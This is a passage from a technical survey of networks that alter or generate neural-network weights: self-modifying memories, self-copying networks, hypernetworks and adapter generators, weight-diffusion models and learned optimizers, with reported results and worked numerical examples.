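3. Each memory takes a step, of a size set by η, towards returning that target when it receives k.

HOPE is not fully self-referential, because a matrix that stays fixed during use still computes the query. To speed up training, HOPE computes all the updates for a chunk of text from the state of its memories at the start of that chunk.

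The second part of HOPE is a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so that the slower blocks can retain information that the faster ones lose. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, HOPE reached a perplexity of 14.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for a Transformer.

HOPE's best-known results are in continual learning, such as learning to translate two new languages one after the other without forgetting the first. These experiments kept the chain of blocks but replaced the self-modifying memories with ordinary attention, so they are not evidence for self-modification. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not solved in general.

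Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied the self-modifying part to images and found that, without a cap on the step size, the numbers grew out of control early in training. They used plain matrices as memories, and because each memory generates its own target, each write multiplies the old memory by another matrix, as in an SRWM. If that matrix stretches the memory by 10% at each step, the memory can be almost 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. The memories also determine later updates, so this growth can cause further growth.

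With the full set of controls, Peng and colleagues proved that no memory can grow in overall size while the network scans an image. Their networks matched or beat the other designs in their image classification comparisons. This form of self-modification worked only after people added a limit that the network can't remove.

### Networks that output their own weights

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) tried to make a neural network that similarly outputs its own weights, hoping that networks able to copy themselves could improve through natural selection.

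A layer usually has far more weights than outputs, so a network can't output all its weights at once. Chang and Lipson's network receives the position of one weight and outputs that weight's value. To copy itself, it does this for each of its 20,100 weights. A fixed random layer converts each position into a form the network can use. The network doesn't reproduce this layer, so the copy must be given the same one.

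The loss is the total squared difference between the real weights and the predicted ones. Unusually, every training step also changes the correct answer. Ordinary training reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10 in 100 passes. Chang and Lipson then alternated training with what they call regeneration, in which the network's predictions replace its actual weights. After ten rounds the loss was 0.86, an average error of about 0.0065 per weight. Regeneration alone quickly shrank all the weights towards zero. A network whose weights are all zero predicts zero for every weight, so it copies itself perfectly but can't do anything else.

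They also trained a network both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 90.4% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.3% for an identical network without the copying task. As training continued, digit recognition improved and copying got much worse, even though the training objective included both.

Copying competed with the useful task, and even a perfect copy is no better than its parent. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that a network trained only to reproduce its weights can't evolve by itself. Copying errors could provide variation, but something would still have to select the better copies, and Chang and Lipson didn't test this.

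### How many levels did anyone measure?

Schmidhuber claimed that self-modifying networks could represent unlimited levels of learning to learn. To test whether they use these levels, an experiment has to distinguish three things that can happen during a run: learning, changes to the learning rule, and changes to the way the rule changes.

Peng and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of changing the learning rule. They let the content memory keep learning within each image, but froze the four memories that determine how it learns. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 82.3% to 81.7%. In HOPE, freezing only the part that produces keys raised average perplexity from 12.2 to 13.8, and freezing only the part that produces values raised it to 13.9. An adjustable learning rule therefore helped slightly on images and more on text.

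These comparisons show that networks with adjustable rules perform better after training, but not that a network's rule improves as it runs. If it did, a network that had just learned one task should learn the next one better. Irie and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check because they presented photographs and characters in both orders. The SRWM classified 53.5% of photographs correctly when they came first and 53.3% when they came after the characters. For characters, the figures were 92.3% when first and 92.9% when second. Practice on one kind of image therefore made almost no difference to learning the other. Perhaps meta-training had already produced a rule that suited both, leaving little to improve.

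None of these experiments isolated a change in how the rule changes. This would be hard in an SRWM because the same entries take part in every level, so researchers can't freeze one level and leave the others free. Irie and colleagues planned to design tasks that specifically measure self-improvement.

Most of the learning happened in the outer loop, which processed 100 billion tokens to find HOPE's starting memories. The changes that HOPE's self-modifying memories make to themselves last for only one text, and VisionHOPE returns to its trained starting memories for each new image. Improvements to the learning rule therefore cannot accumulate from one run to the next in either network.

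Only the outer loop selects for useful self-modifications, because gradient descent during training favours starting weights that lead to them. During use, an SRWM or HOPE applies every change to its weights without checking whether it helps. Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a network's changes to itself will keep serving its training objective over a long enough run.

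## Hypernetworks: networks that output another network's weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Unlike a self-referential matrix, it doesn't change the weights it runs on. Its input describes what the other network should be or do, and can be a layer's position, a diagram of an architecture, a sentence about a task, or a whole document. After training, a hypernetwork can produce new weights in seconds, whereas gradient descent may need hours or days.

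### Training one network through another

The network from the earlier example has one weight, w = 2, and should output 9 when it receives 3. Now a hypernetwork computes w by multiplying a description z by its own weight θ. With z = 0.5 and θ = 4, one training step goes as follows.

1. The hypernetwork outputs w = 4 × 0.5 = 2.
2. The main network outputs 6, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −18, as before.
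3. A change in θ changes w by half as much, so the gradient with respect to θ is −18 × 0.5 = −9.
4. With a step size of 0.01, θ rises to 4.09, which raises w to 2.045.

Training never adjusts w directly. The same step also changes the weight for every other description, so for z = 1 it goes from 4 to 4.09. Because all descriptions share the hypernetwork's parameters, it can produce sensible weights for a description it has never received, but it usually fits each description less exactly than separate training would.

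In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) used the method to reduce the number of trained weights in image classifiers. Each layer of a classifier had its own short vector, and one hypernetwork turned these vectors into the layers' weights. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a vector of four numbers and a hypernetwork with 4,240 weights generated a layer of 12,544 weights. Accuracy was 99.24%, against 99.28% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the hypernetwork cut a 40-layer classifier from 2.2 million trained weights to 0.15 million, but the error rate rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase to the shared generator, which makes the layers' weights more alike even though different layers need different kinds.

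"HyperNetworks" also describes a version that adjusts the weights of a recurrent network at every step, much as a fast-weight network does. Generating whole matrices took too much memory, so the hypernetwork only rescales the rows of a fixed matrix. This version predicted the next character of a text better than an ordinary network with a third more weights (1.265 bits per character versus 1.306). It also raised the BLEU score of a large English–French translation system from 38.95 to 40.03.

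### Weights for architectures the generator has never seen

A graph hypernetwork takes a network's architecture as input and outputs weights for that network. Chris Zhang and colleagues introduced the design in 2018 as a quick way to rank candidate architectures. *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2021) introduced GHN-2, a graph hypernetwork designed to predict weights good enough to use.

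1. It represents the architecture as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a layer, and the arrows show where each output goes. Every node starts with a vector that encodes the type of operation and the shape of its weights.
2. The nodes exchange information along the arrows, so each vector comes to reflect the operations around it.
3. A decoder turns each vector into a block of weights, which the program copies or cuts to fit the layer.
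4. During training, the resulting network classifies some images, and the gradient of its loss passes back through the generated weights into the hypernetwork.

The training set contained a million computer-generated architectures. Knyazev and colleagues never trained these networks individually, because that would have taken far too much computation. They then tested GHN-2 on new architectures, including ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 24 million weights.

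| Source of the weights | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10, new architectures | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| GHN-2, no further training | 66.9% | 58.6% |
| Gradient descent, 1 pass through the data | 46.1% | 61.8% |
| Gradient descent, 5 passes | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| Gradient descent, 50 passes | 88.5% | 93.5% |

For an average new architecture, less than a second of computation replaced nearly five passes through the training data. The results were much worse for architectures unlike those in the training set. A vision transformer with predicted weights reached 11.4% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, whereas 50 passes of training brought it to 75.7%.

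Part of the shortfall comes from having to generate weights for so many architectures. When Knyazev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on only a few architectures, the weights it generated for them were about as accurate on the training images as weights trained by gradient descent. This accuracy generally fell as they added architectures.

Predicted weights can also be a starting point for ordinary training. Those from GHN-2 helped when data were scarce. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 56.4% accuracy from predicted weights, 41.0% from random weights, and 89.2% from weights fully trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, GHN-2's weights were a worse starting point than random ones.

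Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023) introduced GHN-3 in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* This hypernetwork has 654 million weights, almost 300 times as many as GHN-2. They tested it on 74 standard image networks. Without further training, even the best ten averaged only 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet. But after one pass through the training data, 55 of the 74 did better when they started from GHN-3's weights than from random ones, by 12.3 percentage points on average.

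Most of this advantage disappeared with longer training. With predicted weights, ResNet-50 led by 14 points after one pass (35.0% to 20.6%) and by 6 after 45 passes, but by only 0.2 after 90 (76.2% to 76.0%). The predicted weights saved time, mainly for people who would stop training early, but hardly changed the result of full training. Training the hypernetwork took almost five days on eight graphics chips, about 24 times the computation needed to train one ResNet-50, so it is worthwhile only if many people use it.

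### The size problem

Language models are much harder to generate because of their size. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in a model with several billion weights, has 16.8 million entries. If the last layer of a hypernetwork computes each entry from 512 internal numbers, that layer alone needs 8.6 billion weights. To generate a whole large model, a hypernetwork would have to output billions of values per request (*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). Graph hypernetworks limit the problem by reusing blocks, and *LoGAH* (2024) extended them to transformers with up to 774 million weights.

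Most later work avoids the problem by generating only a small change to an existing model. The change takes the form of a low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper:

W′ = W + B A

W stays frozen. For an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W has. The hypernetwork's last layer shrinks in proportion, to about 34 million weights.

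The product B A is the sum of eight outer products, so a rank-8 adapter amounts to eight fast-weight writes, computed in advance and stored. The adapter can respond to only eight combinations of the matrix's inputs. This would severely limit a network built from scratch, but often doesn't limit one that already has most of the abilities it needs as much. In 2023, *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* used a hypernetwork to turn a list of a dialect's grammatical features into an adapter for that dialect.

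### Adapters from a description of a task

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to generate adapters from a short written description of a task. They used two training methods. In reconstruction, the hypernetwork learns to reproduce the weights of already trained adapters. In the other method, each generated adapter is put into the language model, and the loss on the task's examples is used to train the hypernetwork. Most of the hypernetwork's weights are in its output layer even when it outputs only adapters, so they compared three output sizes.

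With reconstruction, the hypernetwork learned nine adapters, and its copies did as well as the originals on the corresponding tests. It can also store hundreds of adapters. The copies are inexact, but they keep the originals' performance, according to Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* announcement. (Sakana AI is the Tokyo company that developed the method.)

On ten benchmarks that the hypernetwork had not trained on, its generated adapters averaged 67.7%, compared with 66.3% for a single adapter trained on many tasks at once, according to the news article *LoRA Adapters On Tap*. The single adapter had not trained on the benchmarks either, so the small 1.4-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the task description helped. The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training* reports that results were better for tasks close to those in the training set and worse when the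 description was vague. Training on more tasks improved performance on new ones.

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) generates adapter weights for a new task from a handful of its questions, without answers. A text encoder condenses the questions, and a decoder expands the result into a full set of adapter matrices. Liang and colleagues trained the generator on pairs of questions and saved adapters. They report gains of up to 30% on new tasks over the best adapter in the training set, with up to 12,000 times less computation than full fine-tuning. Those adapters were for other tasks, so the gains show that the generator can adapt to a new task but don't establish whether it can match an adapter trained on that task's answers.

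### Adapters that replace part of the prompt

A user can also give a language model new information by putting it in the prompt, but the model must process that text again in each new conversation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead turns a document into an adapter, so the model can answer questions about it without the text in the prompt. The hypernetwork splits the document into chunks of 8,000 tokens and produces a rank-8 adapter for each.

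Its training imitates context distillation, a slower method that trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its prompt. The adapter is therefore trained to match the prompted model. The aim is to reduce the computing resources needed for later questions, and nothing in the training rewards better answers than the prompted model's.

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison with both prompting and fine-tuning. Its system, PAW, turns a description of a small text task, such as "classify if this is urgent", into an adapter for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

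1. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the user's description more clearly and adds examples.
2. A second model of the same size processes both versions, and the system averages its internal activations into one vector.
3. A small network turns this vector into about 25,000 mixing coefficients.
4. These coefficients combine shared sets of 64 matrices into a rank-64 adapter for every layer, with 38.5 million numbers in total.
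5. The small model runs with this adapter and with the rewritten description in its prompt.

Training changes only the second model, the small network, and the shared matrices. PAW can't set all 38.5 million numbers independently, because every adapter is a mixture of the same shared matrices. Zhang and colleagues tried several designs that were more flexible, and all did worse.

OpenAI's gpt-5.2 wrote the ten million training examples. The table shows how often each method gave exactly the right output for new tasks from the same source.

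| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-weight model, prompt only | 9.8% |
| Same model, one adapter trained on all tasks | 52.1% |
| Same model, all weights fine-tuned on all tasks | 58.4% |
| Same model with PAW | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompt only | 85.5% |
| gpt-5.2, prompt only | 96.1% |

The small model could hardly follow a written instruction, and the adapter made up for most of this. Larger models need much less help, and one with 20 billion weights did better than PAW from the prompt alone. PAW's advantage is cost: it produces an adapter in 2.3 seconds, and the small model then needs about a fiftieth of the memory of Qwen3-32B. (The score for gpt-5.2 is flattering, since it also wrote the reference answers.)

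PAW did less well on 1,618 task descriptions submitted by users. It got 50.7% right and the larger Qwen3-32B got 51.9%, whereas PAW had led by five points on the first test.

### Hypernetworks that produce their own successors

Unlike these generators, the graph hypernetworks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) can write new generators. One part of each hypernetwork writes the weights of a network that performs a task, and the other writes changes to a copy of the whole hypernetwork.

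1. A parent makes an exact copy of itself.
2. It processes the graph of its own architecture and computes how widely the changes to each part should vary.
3. It draws random numbers with that spread, and a fixed random layer expands them into changes for all the adjustable weights.
4. It scales the changes by a mutation rate, which it also computes, and adds them to the copy.
5. Parents and offspring each write a task network. The hypernetworks whose task networks score highest become the next parents.

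The fixed layer deals with the size problem. A layer that outputs all the hypernetwork's weights would add more weights to output, and so on without end. The fixed layer never changes, so the hypernetwork doesn't have to generate it. Chang and Lipson's self-copying network also relied on a fixed random layer.

In the main experiment, the task network balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 600 generations, Pedersen and colleagues swapped the left and right controls, and after 1,000 they swapped them back. In all ten runs, the hypernetworks recovered a perfect score after both swaps, usually within a few generations. None of five other evolutionary methods did so consistently. On a harder task, controlling a four-legged robot, the hypernetworks scored above 2,000 points within 1,000 generations. Standing still earns about 1,000 points, and the best possible score is about 4,000.

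The way the hypernetworks modified themselves also varied over time. Differences within the population grew after each swap, when the old solutions had stopped working. In the robot task, they shrank sharply once a population had learned to walk. This pattern emerged without being programmed, because the offspring also inherit mutation rates.

The process that produces improvements did adapt, but this doesn't show that it keeps getting better. A large mutation rate helps after a swap and hurts later, so the hypernetworks may only have been adjusting the same search to new conditions. One test would be to start evolution on an unfamiliar task from both early and late generations and check whether the late ones improve faster, but Pedersen and colleagues didn't run it.

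Selection also can't identify which network will have the best descendants. In a simpler navigation task, the hypernetwork that performed best before the environment changed had no lasting line of descendants, and the best one afterward came from a different branch. The population could still evolve in ways that its best member no longer could. The method also scales badly, since the hypernetwork grows quickly with the size of the task network.

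### Better than the networks they learned from?

Generators have outperformed some of the networks they learned from, but only in limited comparisons. Text-to-LoRA matched the nine adapters it learned to copy. Drag-and-Drop LLMs outperformed the adapters it learned from on tasks those adapters were not trained for. Graph hypernetworks learned from images rather than from trained networks, and the weights they generated performed far worse than fully trained weights.

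PAW scored 15 points higher than a fully fine-tuned version of the same small model, but well below gpt-5.2, which generated PAW's training data. The fine-tuned model used one set of weights for every task, while PAW generated a new adapter for each. A stricter comparison would train a separate adapter for each task on plenty of examples. A follow-up, *Compile by Training* (2026), starts with PAW's adapter and trains it further on examples that larger models generate for that task.

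Even a clear win over such a teacher wouldn't start a cycle of self-improvement, because PAW produces a small model that sorts emails or repairs badly formatted text and can't write adapters. *vSFT* (2026) goes further by using a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly, but it does so in response to a supervisor's comments, so the agent doesn't judge for itself what to improve.

Most hypernetworks also produce only one set of weights for each description, so if those weights are poor, running the hypernetwork again doesn't help. Pedersen and colleagues added randomness so that there would be alternatives to select from. Generators that start from random noise produce such alternatives by design.

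## Diffusion models that generate network weights

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into something that resembles their training data. A diffusion model trained on the weights of existing networks can generate weights for new ones. Unlike most hypernetworks, it produces a different result from each sample of noise. It usually learns only to imitate trained networks, so someone first has to train many of them by gradient descent.

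### From a collection of networks to a new one

*Reimagining Parameter Space Exploration with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and Guan, 2025) used the standard procedure to generate adapters for a network that identifies animals in photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti.

1. They fine-tuned an adapter for each of ten camera sites. They kept training after it had converged and saved 300 checkpoints (copies of the weights) per site.
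2. They flattened each checkpoint into one list of about 340,000 numbers.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the list and a decoder restores it.
4. They mixed the compressed lists with varying amounts of random noise, and trained another network, the denoiser, to recover the originals.
5. To make a new adapter, they started from pure noise, let the denoiser remove it in steps, and expanded the result with the decoder.

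The mixture in step 4 has the form

zₜ = √a z + √(1 − a) ε

where z is a compressed value, ε is the noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. With z = 2, ε = −1 and a = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. A denoiser that correctly estimates the noise as −1 can recover z as (1 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. But many other combinations of signal and noise also give 1, so the denoiser can only make an average guess. This is why sampling takes many small steps, with a new guess at each.

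The denoiser also received an encoded photograph of each site's background to indicate which site's adapter to generate. At one site the generated adapters averaged 93.8% accuracy and the fine-tuned ones 94.2%, and the results for the other nine sites were similarly close. The method failed for sites outside the training data, which is not very surprising given that it was trained on only ten.

Several newer systems use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. It mixes data and noise along a straight line, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the data.

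### Why weights are harder to generate than images

If two hidden units swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. This is called permutation symmetry. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units that replace negative numbers with zero. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. With the units in either order, the network returns its input, so 3 gives 3 and −3 gives −3.

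With the incoming weights first, the list of weights is (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the units reverses every sign, giving (−1, 1, −1, 1), but leaves the function unchanged. The average of the two lists is (0, 0, 0, 0), a network that always outputs zero. Averages matter here because a denoiser's best guess is a weighted average of the possible originals. The number of equivalent lists grows very quickly with the number of units. A layer of 10 hidden units has 3.6 million possible orders, and two layers of 32 units have about 7 × 10⁷⁰.

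One way to handle differences in unit order is to reorder the units of every network in the training set to match a reference network as closely as possible. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) did this before training a flow-matching generator. Another way is to train the generator only on checkpoints from a single training run, where the units stay in the same order, but these networks are nearly alike.

Weights may also vary in more ways than images do. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many numbers it takes to describe the variation within a dataset. One version of the estimate gave 24 for CIFAR-10 images and 100 for the weights of networks trained to classify them.

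### Asking for a particular loss

Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) introduced G.pt in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. G.pt takes a network's current weights, its current loss and a desired loss, and generates new weights intended to reach the desired loss. It was trained on pairs of earlier and later checkpoints from the same training run, using a dataset of 23 million checkpoints from more than 100,000 runs.

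The networks were tiny. One that balanced a pole on a cart had 1,250 weights, one that classified photographs had 5,370, and one that recognised handwritten digits had 7,960. G.pt could turn random weights into a good solution in one update. Adam and ordinary gradient descent needed thousands of steps to match it, but with enough steps they overtook it. Zeng and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.0% for the generated digit classifiers and 94.4% for the trained ones.

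### Larger networks and game-playing policies

In 2024, Kai Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Network Diffusion, or p-diff. In their main experiment, they took a trained ResNet-18 image classifier, trained it for one more pass through the data, and saved 300 checkpoints at consecutive steps. P-diff generated only the last two normalisation layers, a tiny part of the network. Networks with the generated layers were more accurate than the checkpoints, which scored about 77% on photographs from 100 classes.

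Wang and colleagues followed this in 2025 with RPG, a recurrent diffusion method for larger networks. It divides the weights into pieces and processes them with a recurrent model. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RPG also learned from closely related networks, which were checkpoints saved while fine-tuning pretrained models.

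In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) generated policies, the networks that choose actions in reinforcement learning. They did the work at Tencent in 2024. Their system generated complete policies for 20 Atari games, each with about 1.69 million weights. On average, the generated policies scored higher than the original policy in 13 games and the same in one. But the system was trained on 200 checkpoints per game that came from fine-tuning the original policy for about as long as it had first been trained, so the extra training may explain the gains. A single generator for 30 tasks, many with smaller networks, produced policies that beat the originals in 13.

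For eight games not in the training data, the generated policies were mostly poor and sometimes worse than random weights. After fine-tuning, however, they scored highest in all eight, in one case 49,220 points against 21,020 for the best random start.

### New networks or copies?

A generator can produce accurate networks by copying good ones, so high accuracy doesn't show that it has made anything new. Zeng and colleagues tested whether G.pt, p-diff, Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion produce new networks. Hyper-Representations generates image classifiers with an autoencoder, and HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape, such as an aeroplane.

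First they measured the distance between the weights of each generated network and those of the nearest training network, accounting for the fact that G.pt might have reordered the units. They compared this with the distance from each training network to its nearest neighbour. The distances are comparable only within a row.

| System | Generated network to nearest training network | Training network to nearest other training network |
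|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 8.1 | 50.0 |
| HyperDiffusion | 7.0 | 109.5 |
| G.pt (digit classifiers) | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| p-diff | 5.4 | 0.3 |

In the first three systems, generated networks were closer to a training network than separately trained networks were to one another. The shapes HyperDiffusion generated differed from the nearest training shapes only in small details, such as the edges of an aeroplane's wings.

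For classifiers, they also compared mistakes, dividing the number of test images that both networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If two networks make five mistakes each and share four, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. A new solution should be accurate without making the same mistakes as any network in the training data.

The simplest alternative to a generator is to add random noise to a network from the training set. Zeng and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the noisy copies were about as novel as the generated networks. The copies often performed as well as or better than the networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations, and about as well as those from HyperDiffusion.

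P-diff beat added noise, but its weights clustered around the average of the training weights, and averaging 16 random checkpoints gave about the same accuracy and novelty. P-diff also looks novel in the table because the training checkpoints were almost identical. Its distance of 5.4 is small compared with the distance of about 44 between ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts.

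Zeng and colleagues tried remedies that reduce copying in image generators, such as shorter training, larger and smaller generators, and regularisation, but none made the generated networks much more novel without making them worse. Adding even one reordered copy of each training network stopped HyperDiffusion from generating recognisable shapes. An ordinary image diffusion model trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers, the same number of examples as HyperDiffusion had, produced new flowers, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the copying.

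The evidence that G.pt copies its training checkpoints is weaker than the evidence against the other models. Peebles and colleagues gave G.pt the random starting weights of runs that were not in its training data. They checked whether each result was closer to the same run's later checkpoints than to any of the millions of checkpoints in the training set. This was always true for the photograph and pole-balancing versions, but for the digit version it fell to 15–20% of results at the lowest requested losses. Zeng and colleagues tested only the digit version, with a requested loss of zero, so their finding may not hold for the other two versions.

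### Later evidence of novelty

Piven and colleagues built permutation symmetry into the generator. Their flow-matching model treats a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights on the connections. Reordering the units in the input network reorders the output weights in the same way. Each training network therefore represents all its reordered versions, and the training networks do not need to be aligned first.

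The training set was 50,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained from its own random start. The similarity scores below compare weights after matching the order of the units, and a score of 1 means the weights are the same up to an overall scale.

| Source of the network | Accuracy | Similarity to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 0.61 |
| Training network plus noise | 74.8% | 0.995 |
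| SANE, an autoencoder method | 72.9% | 0.98 |
| p-diff | 10.0% | 0.23 |
| Piven and colleagues | 75.3% | 0.63 |

The new generator's networks worked, and they differed from the training networks about as much as the training networks differed from one another. SANE's networks were close to copies, and p-diff's did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that generators can do more than copy, at least for networks with about 20,000 weights. But the generated networks were still 4.3 points less accurate than trained ones, and Piven and colleagues didn't test tasks outside the training data.

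Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, generated complete language models with up to 355 million weights. At each of three sizes, they trained 100 models with the GPT-2 architecture on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. The generator then produced a model for a mixture left out of its training. The generated model's perplexity differed from that of the model trained on that mixture by an average of 4.1% at the smallest size and 5.1% at the largest. Picking the available model with the most similar mixture gave larger differences, 5.8% and 6.0%, which indicates that the generator did more than copy the models it was trained on.

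But the margin was small, and at the largest size the generated model was closer in only 43 of 85 cases. The task was also easier than generating a language model from scratch, because all the models of one size shared the first 85% of their training. This kept their units in the same order, and the shared model was already within 11–13%. Biggs and colleagues also fitted the compression step to every model, including those they withheld from the generator. Results were poor for mixtures with only one kind of text, which lie at the edge of the range.

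### Could a generator beat the best network it learned from?

A denoiser is trained to generate weights that resemble those of the networks in the collection. The training objective does not favor samples that perform better than all of those networks, so any improvement has to come from something other than that objective.

Averaging is one possible source of these gains, because it can cancel out random differences between checkpoints. This probably explains p-diff's gain. Biggs and colleagues found a similar gain on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. For mixtures inside the range, the generated models at the two smaller sizes gave the right ending a slightly higher probability than the real models did. Most of this gain also appeared when they just compressed and restored the real models. Gains of this kind stop once the random differences are gone.

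A generator can also combine abilities that its training networks have separately. Piven and colleagues trained one on networks that predict incomes in either California or Puerto Rico. When they requested a point between the two, it produced single networks that did about as well across both places as a pair of networks with combined outputs. The generated networks did better across both places than any training network, but did not outperform the specialized networks on the places those were trained for.

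G.pt allows a more direct attempt, because a user can request a lower loss than any in the training data. Peebles and colleagues report that G.pt follows requests well if they fall within the range of its training data, but has little ability to go beyond it. They also fed its output back in and requested a low loss again. This helped when the starting weights were of a kind not in the training data, but otherwise the improvements were usually minor.

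A more promising approach would be to generate many networks, test them, add the best to the collection and retrain the generator. Selecting the best networks would favor better performance, which imitation alone does not. None of these studies tried this. The generator would have to produce useful new variations, since near-copies leave little to select from. The loop would also improve only the generated networks, not the design of the generator, which is usually far too large to generate itself. The version of G.pt for digit classifiers has 378 million weights, about 47,000 times as many as the networks it produces.

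## Learned optimizers: networks that compute weight updates

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes while a network trains. In gradient descent and Adam, that rule is a formula written by people. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network. Most hypernetworks and weight-generating diffusion models produce finished weights, whereas a learned optimizer makes thousands of small changes to existing weights. Its own weights come from training, which requires an optimizer, so a good learned optimizer might be able to train a better one. Researchers at Google tested this idea in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

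### A network in place of the formula

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a step size. A learned optimizer starts from similar information. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design in which each step goes as follows.

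1. For each weight, a small network receives the gradient and running averages of past gradients and their squares.
2. The network returns two numbers, a direction d and a magnitude m.
3. The weight changes by −0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m).

The same small network computes the update for every weight, so a tiny optimizer can train a model with a billion weights. To meta-train the optimizer, an outer loop runs it on a model for a number of training steps, called an unroll, then changes the optimizer's weights in the direction that would have lowered the model's loss.

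Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a two-layer LSTM with 20 units per layer as the optimizer. It kept a separate memory for each weight, so it could learn what to remember about past gradients. They trained the LSTM with Adam, using unrolls of 20 steps.

After meta-training on a handwritten-digit classifier with 20 hidden units, the LSTM reached a lower loss in 100 steps than Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers with tuned step sizes. It kept this lead when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second layer, and when training lasted 200 steps. But it failed when the hidden units replaced negative numbers with zero instead of applying a smooth S-shaped function. The survey *Learning to Optimize* (2021) reports that LSTM optimizers also usually give poor results when run for many more steps than they were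 trained on.

### Why long training runs are hard to learn from

The obvious remedy is to meta-train on longer unrolls, but the gradients then become unusable. A model with one weight is enough to see why. Suppose its loss is ½θ², the weight starts at θ = 1, and the optimizer has only one adjustable number, the step size α. The gradient is θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − α. After T steps the loss is

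½(1 − α)^(2T)

and its derivative with respect to α, which the outer loop uses to improve α, is

−T(1 − α)^(2T − 1)

| Step size | Derivative after 2 steps | Derivative after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | −1.458 | −0.33 |
| α = 2.5 | 6.75 | about 1.5 × 10⁸ |

With an outer step size of 0.01, the first value raises α from 0.1 to about 0.115, a sensible improvement. The last value has the correct sign, since 2.5 is too large, but it would change α to about −1.5 million. When α is 2.5, every step overshoots zero and leaves θ 1.5 times as far from it as before, and the derivative grows with the error.

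The same problem is less predictable in models with many weights, because a slight change to the optimizer can make a working run diverge. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) therefore describe the outer loss as extremely uneven in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*.

Short unrolls keep the gradients manageable but can favour the wrong optimizer. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1, and its loss is ½(10*a*² + *b*²). A step size of 0.1 brings *a* to zero in one step but reduces *b* by only 10% per step. A step size of 0.18 makes *a* overshoot zero, but each step brings both weights about a fifth closer to zero. After one step, the loss is 0.405 with the smaller step size and 3.5 with the larger one. After 20 steps, it is 0.0074 with the smaller and 0.0008 with the larger. An outer loop that minimized the loss after one step would therefore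 select 0.1, even though 0.18 is much better over 20 steps.

Evolution strategies avoid both problems by estimating the outer gradient without backpropagating through the run.

1. Add a small random change to the optimizer's weights to make one copy, and subtract the same change to make another.
2. Let both copies train the same model, from the same starting weights and with the same data.
3. Move the optimizer's weights towards the copy that achieved the lower loss, by an amount that depends on the difference.
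4. Average this over many random changes.

The averaging also smooths out the uneven outer loss. But each pair of runs provides only one comparison, so the method needs a lot of computation. A later version, persistent evolution strategies, updates the optimizer after each segment of a run, often every 50 steps. It keeps a running total of the random changes from earlier segments to account for an early change's effect on a much later loss. This removes the bias of short unrolls but makes the estimates noisier.

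### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

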